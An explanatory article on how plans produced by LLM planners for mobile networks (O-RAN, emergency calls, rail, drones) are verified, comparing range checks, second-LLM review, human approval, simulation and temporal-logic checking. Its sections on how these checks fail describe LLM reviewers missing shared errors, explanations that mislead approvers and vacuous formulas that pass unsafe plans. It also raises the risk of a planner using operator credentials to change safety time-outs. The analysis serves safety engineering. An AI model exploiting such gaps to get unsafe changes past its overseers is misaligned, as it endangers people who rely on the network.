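# Verifying plans made by language models for safety-critical wireless networks

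## Language-model planners in wireless networks

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, code or structured commands in response to an input. An LLM planner uses such a model to turn a goal and a network's current state into a plan, which is a set of network actions, with their parameters, order and timing, that the network has not yet carried out. Researchers and vendors have built LLM planners for mobile networks since about 2023, and since November 2025 at least one operator, Deutsche Telekom, has let one change settings in its live network. Mobile networks carry emergency calls, and some also carry railway communications, drone links and control signals for industrial machines, so a faulty plan can endanger people. Verifying a plan means checking it against stated requirements by mathematical proof, by simulation or by limits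 that software enforces while the network runs.

### The radio network

A phone connects by radio to a base station, usually a mast or rooftop site with antennas and the computers that run them. Each base station serves one or more cells. A cell is the area that one transmitter covers on one frequency band. Cells can overlap. A low-frequency cell may reach several kilometres, while higher-frequency cells inside it add capacity where crowds gather. The base stations and the software that controls them make up the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, which identifies subscribers and routes their calls and data.

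A handover moves a phone's active connection from one cell to another. The phone measures the signals of neighbouring cells and reports them, and the network then orders the switch. Software can also order handovers to relieve a crowded cell. The main settings are how much stronger the new cell's signal must be and for how long. A margin that is too small makes phones switch repeatedly between cells, and one that is too large may cause a moving phone to lose its old cell before it connects to the new one.

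Base stations draw power even when they carry almost no traffic, and sleep mode saves some of that power by switching off part or all of a cell's radio equipment. The lightest sleep modes last a fraction of a millisecond. In the deepest, the cell transmits nothing for hours and phones cannot find it, so another cell has to cover its area.

In 4G and 5G, a cell divides its radio capacity into resource blocks, which a scheduler in the base station reassigns among phones about every millisecond. Each block consists of 12 adjacent narrow carrier frequencies, which together span 180 kilohertz in 4G. The share of blocks in use is a common key performance indicator (KPI), the industry's term for a measured quantity such as data rate, delay or the proportion of dropped calls.

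A network slice is a virtual network that runs on shared equipment and has its own performance targets. In RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson update* (2026), the speed-test company Ookla gives the examples of low delay for gaming, high bandwidth for video, and high reliability for industrial devices and emergency services. In the RAN, a slice is largely a claim on resource blocks. If an operator guarantees 30% of a busy cell's blocks to one slice, every other user of the cell competes for the remaining 70%.

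### The O-RAN control path

O-RAN splits the radio access network (RAN) into parts from different vendors, joined by open interfaces. Most research on LLM planners for radio networks assumes this architecture because it gives outside software a standard way to read measurements and issue commands. The software runs on two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) describes them as the operating system for third-party network applications.

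| Part of the network | What runs there | Time scale | How it acts on the parts below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management layer, which contains the non-real-time RIC | rApps: long-term policy, analysis, model training | 1 second and longer | A1 carries policies to the near-real-time RIC; O1 carries configuration to the base stations |
| Near-real-time RIC | xApps: traffic steering, interference control | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | E2 carries commands to the base-station software |
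| Base station | Scheduler | Below 10 milliseconds | Radio transmission |

Measurements travel the other way, over E2 for fast control and over O1 for management. The R1 interface connects rApps to the non-real-time RIC.

LLMs are slow for real-time network control. *The LLM as a Network Operator* (Giwa, Adewole and colleagues, 2025) gives a time of hundreds of milliseconds to seconds for one answer, and *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026) cites a system that takes 11.8 seconds to process one request. Most designs therefore place the LLM in an rApp and leave fast decisions to conventional xApps. Gajjar and Shah propose adding small, compressed language models to the near-real-time RIC. These models would adjust the goals and limits of the faster algorithms but would not schedule traffic themselves.

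The delay limits how often an LLM planner can act but does little to limit what one plan can change. Twelve seconds is ample time to decide which of a city's cells should sleep until morning. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN research, lists LLM systems that together use all three control interfaces (A1, E2 and O1).

### From a sentence to a plan

Suppose an operator types, "Save energy tonight without harming emergency calls." Network engineers call such a statement of goals an intent. Giwa and colleagues describe how a design that nobody has yet deployed would handle a similar request, to reduce energy use in a downtown sector between midnight and 6 a.m. Most of the steps in this example come from their account.

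An intent service inside an rApp first checks that the request is of a permitted kind and rewrites it as a structured record with an objective (least energy), a period, an area and a constraint (emergency calls). A telemetry engine condenses the network's measurements into a summary short enough for the LLM to take in. The LLM receives the record and the summary, and outputs a plan. For a wide-coverage cell A with a smaller capacity cell B inside it, the plan might read as follows, with invented values:

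1. At midnight, send a policy over A1 that tells the traffic-steering xApp to move phones from B to A. The xApp orders the handovers over E2.
2. Reserve 10% of A's resource blocks for emergency traffic.
3. Once B has had no connected phones for 15 minutes, put B to sleep over O1.
4. Wake B at 6 a.m., or earlier if A's load stays above 60% of its blocks for two minutes.

The operator's sentence did not specify the 10%, the 15 minutes or the 60%, so the planner had to choose them. The phrase "without harming" gave no numerical limit.

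Published designs contain similar parameters. In *Agentic Open RAN* (2026), a cell counts as idle when its number of connected phones, resource-block use and scheduled data rate all stay low for a set window. Separate thresholds determine when it wakes, and a guard on the rate of arriving handovers adds a further restriction. The LLM sets most of these values within preset bounds. An energy-saving agent watches the cells and proposes each sleep or wake over O1, subject to cooldown timers and limits on groups of cells. The LLM therefore produces a rule that other software will apply for hours, and the resulting actions depend on traffic that has not yet arrived.

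A plan includes the order and timing of its actions as well as the actions themselves. A1, E2 and O1 are separate paths with different delays, so commands may take effect out of order. *VeraRAN* (2026) describes a cell that goes to sleep before the handover away from it has taken effect, even though every command and the final state are valid. Step 3 above avoids this by waiting for B to empty. If the planner had written "at 12:05" instead, a slow handover could have left a caller on a cell that was shutting down.

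Between the LLM and the network, Giwa and colleagues place an adapter. It accepts only commands from a small formal language, and a validator gives each command a 1 or a 0 according to whether its units, bounds and safety conditions hold. Commands that pass go out over A1, E2 or O1. In their notation the whole planner is a function

O: I × S → A × S,

where I is the set of possible intents, S the set of network states and A the set of feasible actions. The S on the right is the state the network moves to, which depends on how phones and radio waves respond as well as on the LLM's output.

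New measurements then start another round of planning. Let F(s) be the state that one round produces from state s. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated rounds converge to a single state, where the planner makes no further changes, if F is a contraction. This means that each round shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a constant factor. Giwa and colleagues do not prove that any actual network meets this condition, and they call a general proof a major open challenge. Even if a network does converge, its final state may be unsafe, for example because a cell that somebody needs is asleep.

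Other software may also conflict with the plan. Gajjar and Shah describe an rApp that enforces energy saving while an xApp schedules traffic for maximum efficiency, so each undoes the other's changes and the network swings between states. In the example, a traffic-steering xApp tuned for data rate might keep sending phones back to B, so B would never become idle.

### Planners in use in 2025 and 2026

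Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, which the company announced as live in November 2025, is the clearest example of an LLM-based system acting on a live radio network. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 model and consists of several agents, which are programs that work on a task over many steps and can use other software. One agent searches public sources for upcoming events in Germany and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures, such as reallocating resources or adjusting configurations, and records the results.

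Deutsche Telekom reported in February 2026 that RAN Guardian had triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the carnival season, the system identified about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites, and adjusted the five sites that reached peak load. The company was extending the system to the Czech Republic and Croatia, and planned the first production releases of a successor, MINDR, for later in 2026. MINDR covers the transport and core networks as well as the RAN.

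These are the operator's own figures, and they measure activity and time saved. Neither announcement gives the number of mistaken or reversed actions, describes a check on an adjustment before it takes effect, or distinguishes the LLM's decisions from those made by ordinary code. The company has said somewhat more about human control. According to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*, its network strategy chief, Ahmed Hafez, said that a human team reviews the agents' actions, but that the operator was happy to let the agents decide for most actions. In October 2026, Tomás's *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* reported that the company would keep human approval for critical changes, so the extent of human control depends largely on which changes it classes as critical.

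Other operators describe automation that may or may not involve an LLM, so without more detail these cases are not evidence about LLM planners. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that handing whole networks to AI was still "years away" (*AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*), though the company analyses trouble tickets automatically and sometimes makes the repair without human action. The same article reports that T-Mobile adjusts antennas automatically when nearby sites fail. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, attributed the recovery of coverage after a January storm to its self-organizing network, a kind of automation that predates LLMs. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* reports that Verizon plans to install Ericsson's controller and a set of AI-based rApps nationwide, but does not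 identify them as LLM planners.

More often, an LLM recommends and a person or another program acts. In November 2026, TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* described agents that analyse data, find faults and propose remedies, with the longer-term ambition of carrying them out without human intervention. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds in the research literature that human approvers, controllers or verification software, rather than the LLM, generally have the authority to commit a change. The production systems it cites are mostly outside radio networks. Alibaba Cloud uses BiAn to rank the likely causes of failures. Confucius, an agent with two years in production, assembles multi-step procedures from existing tools, and each workflow is verified before any step that could alter the network.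 Where an LLM gives objectives to a separate controller, as in many O-RAN designs, Zhang and colleagues found mainly benchmarks and research prototypes.

Several radio systems are at the trial stage. Vivo Brazil is testing an Ericsson service that turns natural language into instructions for rApps, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. Aira Technologies (2026) uses generative AI to write the rApps themselves from an operator's intent. In 2025, it ran one of these rApps with AT&T and Ericsson in a test environment built to resemble AT&T's network. The verifier then has to check a program that will keep producing actions, which is harder to inspect than a short list of steps.

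Research prototypes go further without putting subscribers at risk. According to *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, AgentRAN's agents issue control actions on X5G, an experimental 5G network. In *Agentic AI for Intent-driven Optimization in Cell-free O-RAN* (2026), LLM agents translate an energy-saving request into an objective and minimum data rates, and a learning algorithm then selects which radio units stay on. This method was tested only in simulation, where it cut the number of active units by 41.93% compared with the baseline schemes.

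The industry measures network automation on a scale from the trade association TM Forum, which runs from Level 0 (manual operation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* places current networks typically at Levels 2 to 3. According to InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026), the operators' alliance NGMN considers Level 4 realistic for networks run by AI agents if safeguards, common standards and human intervention are in place, and expects operational use to gradually replace isolated trials.

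### Safety-critical uses

Deutsche Telekom presents RAN Guardian as a tool for managing capacity at public events. If a visitor collapses at a Christmas market, the emergency call depends on the same cells, so a plan meant only to manage load or energy can also affect a safety service. Five uses often come up in discussions of safety-critical wireless networks. In each, the main danger of a bad plan is that a message is lost or arrives late.

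- Emergency calls: a plan that puts to sleep the only cell reaching a valley or a basement leaves people there unable to call for help.
- Rail: an overloaded trackside cell could delay a driver's alarm call to other trains or, on lines with radio-based signalling, bring trains to a halt because their permission to proceed has not arrived.
- Drones: an aircraft flying beyond its pilot's sight could lose its command link over a populated area if a plan switched off a cell along the route.
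- Remote driving: a plan that reduced the resource blocks available for a vehicle's video could leave the remote driver steering by an outdated picture.
- Industrial control: added delay on a wireless link could stop a machine in the middle of an operation or, if no time-out protects the link, let it keep moving after an order to stop.

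## What counts as verifying a plan

Papers on LLM planners use "verification" for checks that establish very different things. *Large Language Models for Next-Generation Wireless Network Management* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts four of them under one heading: testing whether generated code runs, prompting the LLM to review its own answer, taking a majority vote among several answers, and running a radio simulator. To compare such checks, we need a common way to state what passing each one is evidence for.

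### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about a plan has three parts: a property, a model of the network, and the conditions under which the guarantee holds. The property is a precise statement about the network's states or the order in which they occur. The model describes which states can follow one another when the network carries out the plan. The conditions are assumptions about the real network that the check does not test.

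Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, write π ⊨ φ for "plan π satisfies property φ". With a model M and conditions C added, the full claim is:

if C holds, every execution in M(π) satisfies φ,

where M(π) is the set of all executions that the model allows when the network carries out π.

For the plan that moves phones from cell B to cell A and then puts B to sleep, the property might be that B never goes to sleep while a phone is connected to it. The model might contain two cells, up to 200 phones, and handovers that take between 0.1 and 5 seconds. The conditions would include a correct count of connected phones. A check could prove the property in this model, but a caller could still lose the connection if a fault made the counter read zero. *VeraRAN* similarly states its guarantee relative to declared properties, a description of the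 events that each command goes through, and bounds on the delays between those events.

Verification checks that a plan meets the stated property φ in the stated model M. Validation checks that φ expresses what the operator meant and that M resembles the network. A plan that passes verification can still do harm if nobody has validated φ and M. In *As You Wish* (2026), which concerns missions for agricultural robots, an LLM without human oversight also writes the temporal-logic formulas (statements about the order of events) used to check the plan. If that LLM misreads the mission, a harmful plan can satisfy the formulas.

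Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but its meaning was correct in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. These percentages may not carry over to current planners, because GPT-4o is now an old model and the benchmark didn't use network problems. The gap between valid syntax and correct meaning still matters, because a verifier will accept a well-formed formula even if its meaning is wrong.

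### The plan and the planner

Proving an LLM planner correct would mean showing that it produces a safe plan for every request and every network state. The requests are open-ended text, the same request can produce different plans on different runs, and the supplier may replace the model. A single plan is much smaller, often a short list of commands, and software can check it before any command takes effect.

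*Soteria* (2026) describes a system for LLM agents in general that works this way. Before a plan runs, the automated verifier Dafny must prove that every tool call meets the tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck at an intermediate step, and that every possible run complies with the stated policies. None of the proofs refers to the LLM that wrote the plan. Gajjar and Shah want the same arrangement in radio networks, where software would treat an LLM's outputs as proposals and check them against logical constraints and the mobile industry's 3GPP standards before execution. In *xTRUCE* (2026), a system that settles conflicts between xApps, the limits likewise hold for the executed action regardless of what the xApps proposed.

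Testing a planner is different from verifying its plans. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025) uses "AI verification" for continuous checks on AI models while they run in the network. Such checks may reveal that a planner has become less reliable, but they do not show whether its next plan is safe. *VeraRAN* compared two planners on plans that had already passed checks on each command. Of the larger model's 177 plans, 51 were unsafe under some combination of delays, compared with 119 of the smaller model's 148. An operator using the larger model would still have needed to check each plan to find the 51 unsafe ones.

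### Soundness and completeness

A check is sound if no unsafe plan passes it. It is complete if it refuses no safe plan. In the notation above,

- soundness: if π passes, then every execution in M(π) satisfies φ;
- completeness: if every execution in M(π) satisfies φ, then π passes.

Both terms are relative to the property φ and the model M, so a sound check can pass a dangerous plan if either is wrong.

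Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a check that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested whether LLM agents can write checkers for given tasks. In all 36 configurations, the checkers accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Many checkers rejected every case of their task, and these produced most of the false rejections that the researchers analysed. In a mobile network, refusing a plan can be unsafe, because the plan might be the one that wakes cell B as a crowd arrives.

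Many checks miss real mistakes and also raise false alarms. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested two verifiers on mistakes LLMs had made in formulating optimization problems. The verifiers found 67% and 79% of the mistakes in constraints, which are the closest equivalent to a network's safety limits. Of their alarms about constraints, 75% and 80% respectively were correct. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound and complete, handles long plans, preserves the meaning of the requirements and lets the agent finish its task.

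### Five kinds of check

| Check | What a pass establishes | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and range check | Each command is well formed and its values lie within set limits | Yes, for those rules | Yes, for those rules |
| Review by a second LLM | A language model reported no fault | No | No |
| Human approval | A responsible person accepted the plan as displayed | No | No |
| Simulation | The property held in the runs that took place | No, unless the runs cover every case | Relative to the simulator, if a single bad run makes a plan unsafe |
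| Formal checking | The property holds in every execution of the model | Yes, relative to the model | Only if the method is exact and finishes |

The table runs from checks on the text of the commands to checks on everything the network might do in response. Later checks do not make earlier ones unnecessary, because they are not always more certain. For example, an LLM can review the whole plan without proving anything about it, while a range check gives a certain result but covers very little.

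Simulation and formal checking both need a model of how the network responds. A simulator tries some of the possible executions, and a digital twin is a simulator that operators keep up to date with measurements from a particular network. Wei and colleagues describe a system that returns the violations found in simulation to the LLM for repair. It reached feasible solutions for just over 80% of its resource-allocation problems, and simulation also identified the answers that were still unusable. Formal methods such as model checking cover all executions of their model, which is usually simpler than a simulator's. They can still reject safe plans. *Soteria*, for example, represents a sub-plan only by its declared contract, so it may reject a safe plan whose sub-plan behaves better than the contract specifies.

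### Schema and range checks

The validator in Giwa and colleagues' design, which gives each command a 1 or a 0, is mostly a check of this kind. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) suggests how much such a check can miss. Its LLM wrote configurations for a small wired network in YANG, a language that defines the structure of configuration data. At first, only 33.33% had correct syntax. Using feedback from an automatic syntax checker, the LLM repaired 87.5% of the faulty ones within five attempts. Only 76.92% of the configurations that passed the syntax check could be deployed without errors. The 51 unsafe plans in *VeraRAN* had also passed a check of schema, ranges and preconditions.

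*EvoRIC* (Bao, Lee and Quek, 2026) places a deterministic check between an LLM and the radio equipment. In the simulated network, each large base station feeds several small ones over wireless links, and an LLM with 3 billion parameters decides how to divide the large station's power among them. Ordinary code extracts the numbers from the LLM's answer and tests whether there is one for each small station and whether the powers add up to no more than the large station's maximum. If either test fails, the system divides the power equally.

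The paper claims that only "physically valid and safe control actions" reach the network. The two tests support "physically valid" much better than "safe". For example, with five small stations, the answer (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) passes both tests even though it gives the whole budget to one station. The other four lose their link to the network, and their users lose service, including emergency calls if no other cell covers the area.

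The check guarantees that total power stays within the budget and that every station has a power value. This assumes that the code has the correct limit and number of stations, and that the equipment transmits at the power the plan specifies. The check needs almost no model because its result does not depend on radio waves or users. For this narrow property, it is both sound and complete.

*EvoRIC* measured performance over 500 test episodes, in which the trained LLM reached a total of 166.57 megabits per second, against 155.45 for a conventional numerical optimizer. The researchers then multiplied some of the reported data rates by 0.25 or 4 without giving the controller any indication of the change, and the LLM's result barely changed (166.46). The paper does not report how often the safety check rejected an answer, so the results do not show how much the network depended on that check.

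### Review by a second LLM

*RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration* (Sarıdaş, Salan et al., 2026) describes a system in which one LLM agent writes configuration files for base stations and another verifies them. The first agent works from a request that specifies, for example, a frequency band and a network identity. The second looks for missing parameters, invalid values, conflicts between parameters and syntax errors, and sends faulty parts back for rewriting. Both run on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers generated 100 files for each combination of ten requests and two ways of writing the file, then tried to start a simulated base station with each file. A file counted as a success if the station started without error and matched the request.

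The review raised the success rate on the hardest request from 39% to 89% when the LLM wrote the whole file at once. The best version, which writes and reviews the file in segments, averaged 94.4% over the ten requests. The loop is meant to continue until the verifier finds no issues, so the verifier had presumably accepted the 5.6% of files that failed. Almost all the remaining errors (99.45%) were invalid values. The framework's reference data lists each parameter's type, allowed range and dependencies, so ordinary code could probably have caught many of these errors.

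Sarıdaş and colleagues do not count the correct files that the verifier sent back, so the verifier's completeness is unknown. A success shows only that one simulated base station starts with the requested settings. The station might still interfere with its neighbours or leave a gap in coverage. In this framework, a person approves the start-up commands before they run.

One advantage of LLM review is that it takes little time or setup. In this experiment, a review took about 30 seconds and required no mathematical model of the network. An LLM can also compare a plan with the operator's own words. A schema check will not detect that a plan ignores the phrase "without harming emergency calls", but a second LLM might. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which LLM reviewers of plans for embodied agents, such as robots, found up to 90% of the faults with no false alarms, though they rate the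 study as having a high risk of bias.

The main objection is that planner and reviewer may share errors, especially when both use the same model. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the consequences. Let p be the share of correct plans before review, and let α be the probability that a reviewer accepts a particular faulty plan. If a plan has to pass k reviews, and reviewers never refuse a correct plan, the share of correct plans among those that pass is

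r_k = p / (p + (1 − p) · E[α^k]),

where E denotes the average over all faulty plans. Suppose half the plans are correct at the start. If α is 0.3 for every faulty plan, five reviews raise the share to 99.8%. In Han's comparison case α still averages 0.3 but varies, so that some faults are obvious and others nearly invisible. Five reviews then give 95.3%, and the failure rate is about 20 times as high. The faults that survive the early reviews are mostly those that the reviewer is worst at seeing. If it can never see one fault in ten, r_k cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%, however many reviews the plan passes.

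Han tests the theory only on synthetic data, but cites a measurement on 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when they checked their own work, but caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. A separate reviewer may therefore help even if it runs on the same model, which fits the jump from 39% to 89% above. In Han's theory, the first review also keeps its full value, while later ones add less than expected. Han recommends changing the model family, the evidence or the tool instead of adding reviews. Changing the family may not be enough, because a panel of nine LLM judges from seven families, which he also cites, supplied only about as much information as two independent votes. For a safety-critical network, LLM review is useful for filtering plans before a sound check, but it is a poor replacement for that check.

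### Human approval

In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) built an rApp that must wait for an operator's approval before anything in the network changes. They tested it on real equipment with two indoor cells. They deliberately set the handover parameters badly, so that a robot dog walking between the cells kept switching from one to the other. The LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, examined the handover events, logs and settings, explained the fault and proposed less sensitive values. After the operator approved, separate software sent the new values to both base stations over O1.

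The researchers measured the frame rate of the dog's video in one run without the rApp and one with it, and the frame rate was noticeably steadier with the rApp. This shows that the process works from end to end on one known fault. The comparison doesn't measure the error rate of the LLM's proposals or how often an operator would approve a harmful one.

An operator may know things that the network's data does not show, such as a road closure that will send ambulances through a different cell. Approval also makes someone responsible for the change. In this design, however, the operator relies largely on an explanation from the LLM that proposed the change, so an omission in its account of the logs can mislead the operator too. The paper's sample explanation does not mention that too large a handover margin can cut off a moving phone, and an operator who did not already know this would have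 no reason to refuse.

Approval covers only the values the operator saw. In the sample dialogue, the operator approves two signal margins of 4 decibels each and a waiting time of 320 milliseconds. A screenshot of the running system shows 6, 4 and 3 as the values sent, without units. Ngo and colleagues label the dialogue simplified, and the numbers may be codes for particular settings, so the difference is not evidence of a fault. Still, before approving values for a live network, an operator would need to see exactly what the software is about to send, in familiar units.

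## Turning safety requirements into properties a machine can check

Safety requirements start from hazards, which European rail standards define as conditions that can lead to an accident. Software can test a plan only against a written property, so engineers usually have to derive properties from the hazards. To do this, they first need to know what happens when the network fails to deliver a message. In some uses, the devices at each end detect the failure and go to a safe state, while in others the loss of service is itself the hazard.

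### When the end devices can stop safely

Rail signalling and industrial control mostly use devices that can stop safely. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), or IEC 61784-3, follows the black channel principle. A black channel is a communication system with at least one part that nobody has shown to meet IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The safety devices check every message themselves, so they don't rely on the channel. The European rail standard EN 50159, *Railway applications* (2026), likewise treats the transmission system as untrusted or not fully trusted. BSI's *Railway applications* describes an older rail standard that uses the properties of an open network to define performance, "but not for safety".

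The January 2025 draft of EN 50159 names more than 20 possible causes of trouble, including misaligned antennas, overload and earthquakes. It reduces their effects to seven message errors: repetition, deletion, insertion, wrong order, corruption, delay and masquerade (a false message that looks genuine). IEC 61784-3 has a very similar list and adds addressing errors. The devices need to detect these errors but not their causes. A bad plan from an LLM would be another cause of the same errors.

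A protocol specified by the OPC Foundation, an industry body, detects errors by giving each message a running number, a sender identifier and a code that reveals corrupted data, and by applying a time-out at the receiver. The receiver discards every faulty message and repeats its request. If errors become too frequent, it stops passing on measured values and supplies fail-safe substitutes, which might stop a motor.

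A bad radio plan would mostly delay or lose messages. In the OPC protocol, only the time-out detects a delay, so a machine's safety under such a plan depends heavily on that one setting. If the time-out is right and a plan overloads the factory's cell, the factory loses production time, but the machine does not keep running on old commands. OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer services* notes that the safe reaction can also cause unnecessary stops or make the system unavailable when several receivers call a function at once.

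Bad plans can still do harm under this principle. The draft of EN 50159 sets no requirements for availability, but calls it a major aspect of operational safety. A stop can create new dangers, for instance if a train halts in a tunnel. The draft's requirements also do not protect against misuse by authorised sources, even unintentional misuse. An LLM planner with the operator's credentials could be such a source if it could change the end devices' own settings, such as the time-out.

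The draft's requirements also depend on the type of network. For a closed network with fixed equipment and known properties, it requires engineers to review, before any configuration change, how the change would affect the safety case (the documented demonstration that the system meets its safety requirements). An LLM planner that reconfigured such a network every night would conflict with this rule unless the safety case already covered its changes. For an open network, the draft already allows for unknown users and for management systems that reroute messages in ways the rail designer does not know. Devices on an open network need stronger defences, but they are designed to tolerate changes more like those a planner would make.

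### When losing service is the hazard

Someone trying to make an emergency call has no safe state to fall back on, because the phone can detect that it has no connection but cannot get help without one. A drone may be programmed to respond to a lost command link, for example by landing, but landing can injure people if the drone is above a crowd. The same railway can have some uses with a safe state and others without one, since a train without permission to proceed can stop, but an alarm call has to get through.

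For these uses, the property must describe the service itself. The following invented example shows how to derive one for emergency calls. Cell A covers a village and the surrounding farms, and the smaller cell B covers only the village centre. Technicians want to take A off the air from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. to replace a part. Cell N, on a neighbouring hill, can reach the whole area if it transmits at higher power. The operator asks an LLM planner to plan the maintenance and adds the requirement "Emergency calls stay possible during maintenance."

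The harm is that an injured person gets no help. The hazard is that an emergency call cannot connect from a place where it normally would. This may happen because no cell covering the place is on the air, those cells have no capacity left, or they have lost their connection to the core network. The plan affects coverage and capacity, so the property should include both. The guarantee holds only if the connection to the core works.

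To get quantities that software can read, engineers could then divide the area into small squares and use a coverage map to list the cells that reach each square. For a square z, let e_z be true when at least one of these cells is on the air and has enough free resource blocks for another emergency call. The property should include only squares where calls worked before the maintenance. Otherwise, a single square that never had a signal would make the checker reject every plan.

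Each step of this derivation depends on an assumption that may not hold. The map may be out of date, a phone indoors may receive a weaker signal than the map predicts, and a call may fail even when blocks are free. These assumptions also belong among the conditions.

### Always and eventually

The sentence about emergency calls concerns a period of time, so the property needs a way to refer to time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of states, s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, in which basic statements such as "cell A is on the air" are true or false. Two of its operators are enough for this example:

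- "Always p", written G p, holds at state s_i if p is true in s_i and in every later state.
- "Eventually p", written F p, holds at state s_i if p is true in s_i or in at least one later state.

A single bad state violates an "always" property, but no record of a network's past can disprove an "eventually" property, because the required condition may still become true. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so "eventually the call connects" holds even if the call connects the next day. A requirement with a deadline, such as "the call connects within ten seconds", needs an extended logic that can express time limits.

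Let m mean that the maintenance on A is under way, and let e mean that e_z is true for every square on the list. The operator's sentence then becomes

G(m → e).

The arrow means "if ... then", and m → e is false only when m is true and e is false. A plan satisfies the formula if it raises N's power, confirms that N covers the area and only then takes A off the air. The formula protects people who start a call during the work. Calls already in progress on A need another property, which requires handovers to finish before A goes off the air.

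A translation that is too weak can look almost the same:

G(m → F e).

The weaker formula G(m → F e) means that whenever maintenance is under way, emergency calls are possible then or at some later time. Suppose a plan takes A off the air at 1:00 and raises N's power at 1:20. Nobody on the farms can call for help during those 20 minutes, so the plan violates G(m → e). It still satisfies the weaker formula, because calls become possible again at 1:20. Even a plan that never uses N satisfies the weaker formula, because A returns at 3:00.

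A formula can also be true for an irrelevant reason. Suppose the software checks the right formula, G(m → e), but reads m from a maintenance flag in the operator's equipment database. The planner takes A off the air with an ordinary sleep command, which does not set the flag, so m is false in every state. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the formula holds for every such plan, including one that turns off all the cells. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Reading the formula will not reveal the mistake, which is in the link between m and the network.

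One test for vacuity is to replace e with a statement that is always false and run the check again. The new formula can hold only if m is never true, so a pass means the original result was vacuous. This test would miss a different fault, in which the list of squares is empty and e is therefore always true. Engineers can catch both faults more simply by submitting a plan that turns off every cell for the two hours and seeing whether the checker rejects it.

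### How well LLMs translate requirements into logic

Operators state many requirements in ordinary language, and few operators can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using LLMs to translate the requirements into formulas. The three systems described here come from general planning, household robotics and cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by software). None was tested on telecom requirements.

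Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested LLM translation of plans and goals from English into formal logic, using a simplified version of PlanBench, a public set of planning problems. The LLM was given a goal, a description of the environment and a plan, all in English, along with one example translation. It wrote a model of the plan, with a variable for each fact, the preconditions and effects of each action, and a counter to keep the actions in order. It also wrote an LTL formula for the goal. The model-checking program NuSMV then checked the model against the formula to determine whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the researchers also had the LLM assess each plan directly.

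| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy of verdicts | Share of accepted plans that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% |

The accuracy figures exclude the cases without a verdict, which were mostly models with faulty syntax. If these cases count as failures, GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict for about 89% of all plans. Its wrong verdicts were mostly rejections of valid plans, which are less dangerous than approvals of invalid ones. With GPT-4o, about 41% of the plans that passed the formal check were invalid, because its translations did not match the original problems.

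For both LLMs, direct judgement was more accurate than translation followed by a formal check. Ramani and colleagues defend the formal route and rightly note that direct judgement offers no guarantee. But the formal check's guarantee applies only to the translated model, and in this test the translation introduced more errors than the check removed. The formal route may do better on network plans with many possible delays, because it is harder to judge every combination of delays by reading the plan.

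The 95.89% also measures verdicts rather than translations, and a wrong model can lead to the right verdict by luck. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent, but they do not report how many. The formulas were simple, stating that the goal is eventually reached. The emergency-call requirement needs an "always", a time period and a list of places, so there are more ways to get it wrong.

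A published example of a translation that is too weak comes from Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*. Their system turns instructions for household robots into LTL and then looks for mistakes in the robot's plan. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the paper gives the formula

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve),

where ∧ means "and". The formula requires each action to happen at some time but says nothing about the order. A robot could serve an empty cup, add the tea and heat the water last, and still satisfy it.

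The system checks each formula's syntax with a program called Spot and lets the LLM retry up to three times. The tea formula has correct syntax, so this check cannot find its problem. Grigorev and colleagues do not report how many translations had the right meaning. The tests are also weak evidence of the formulas' value, because another LLM, not a model checker, judges the plan. This LLM receives each action with its neighbours and the basic statements taken from the formula. Corrected plans averaged 9.47 ordering errors with the full system, 9.80 without the translation step, and 16.48 without the LLM's review.

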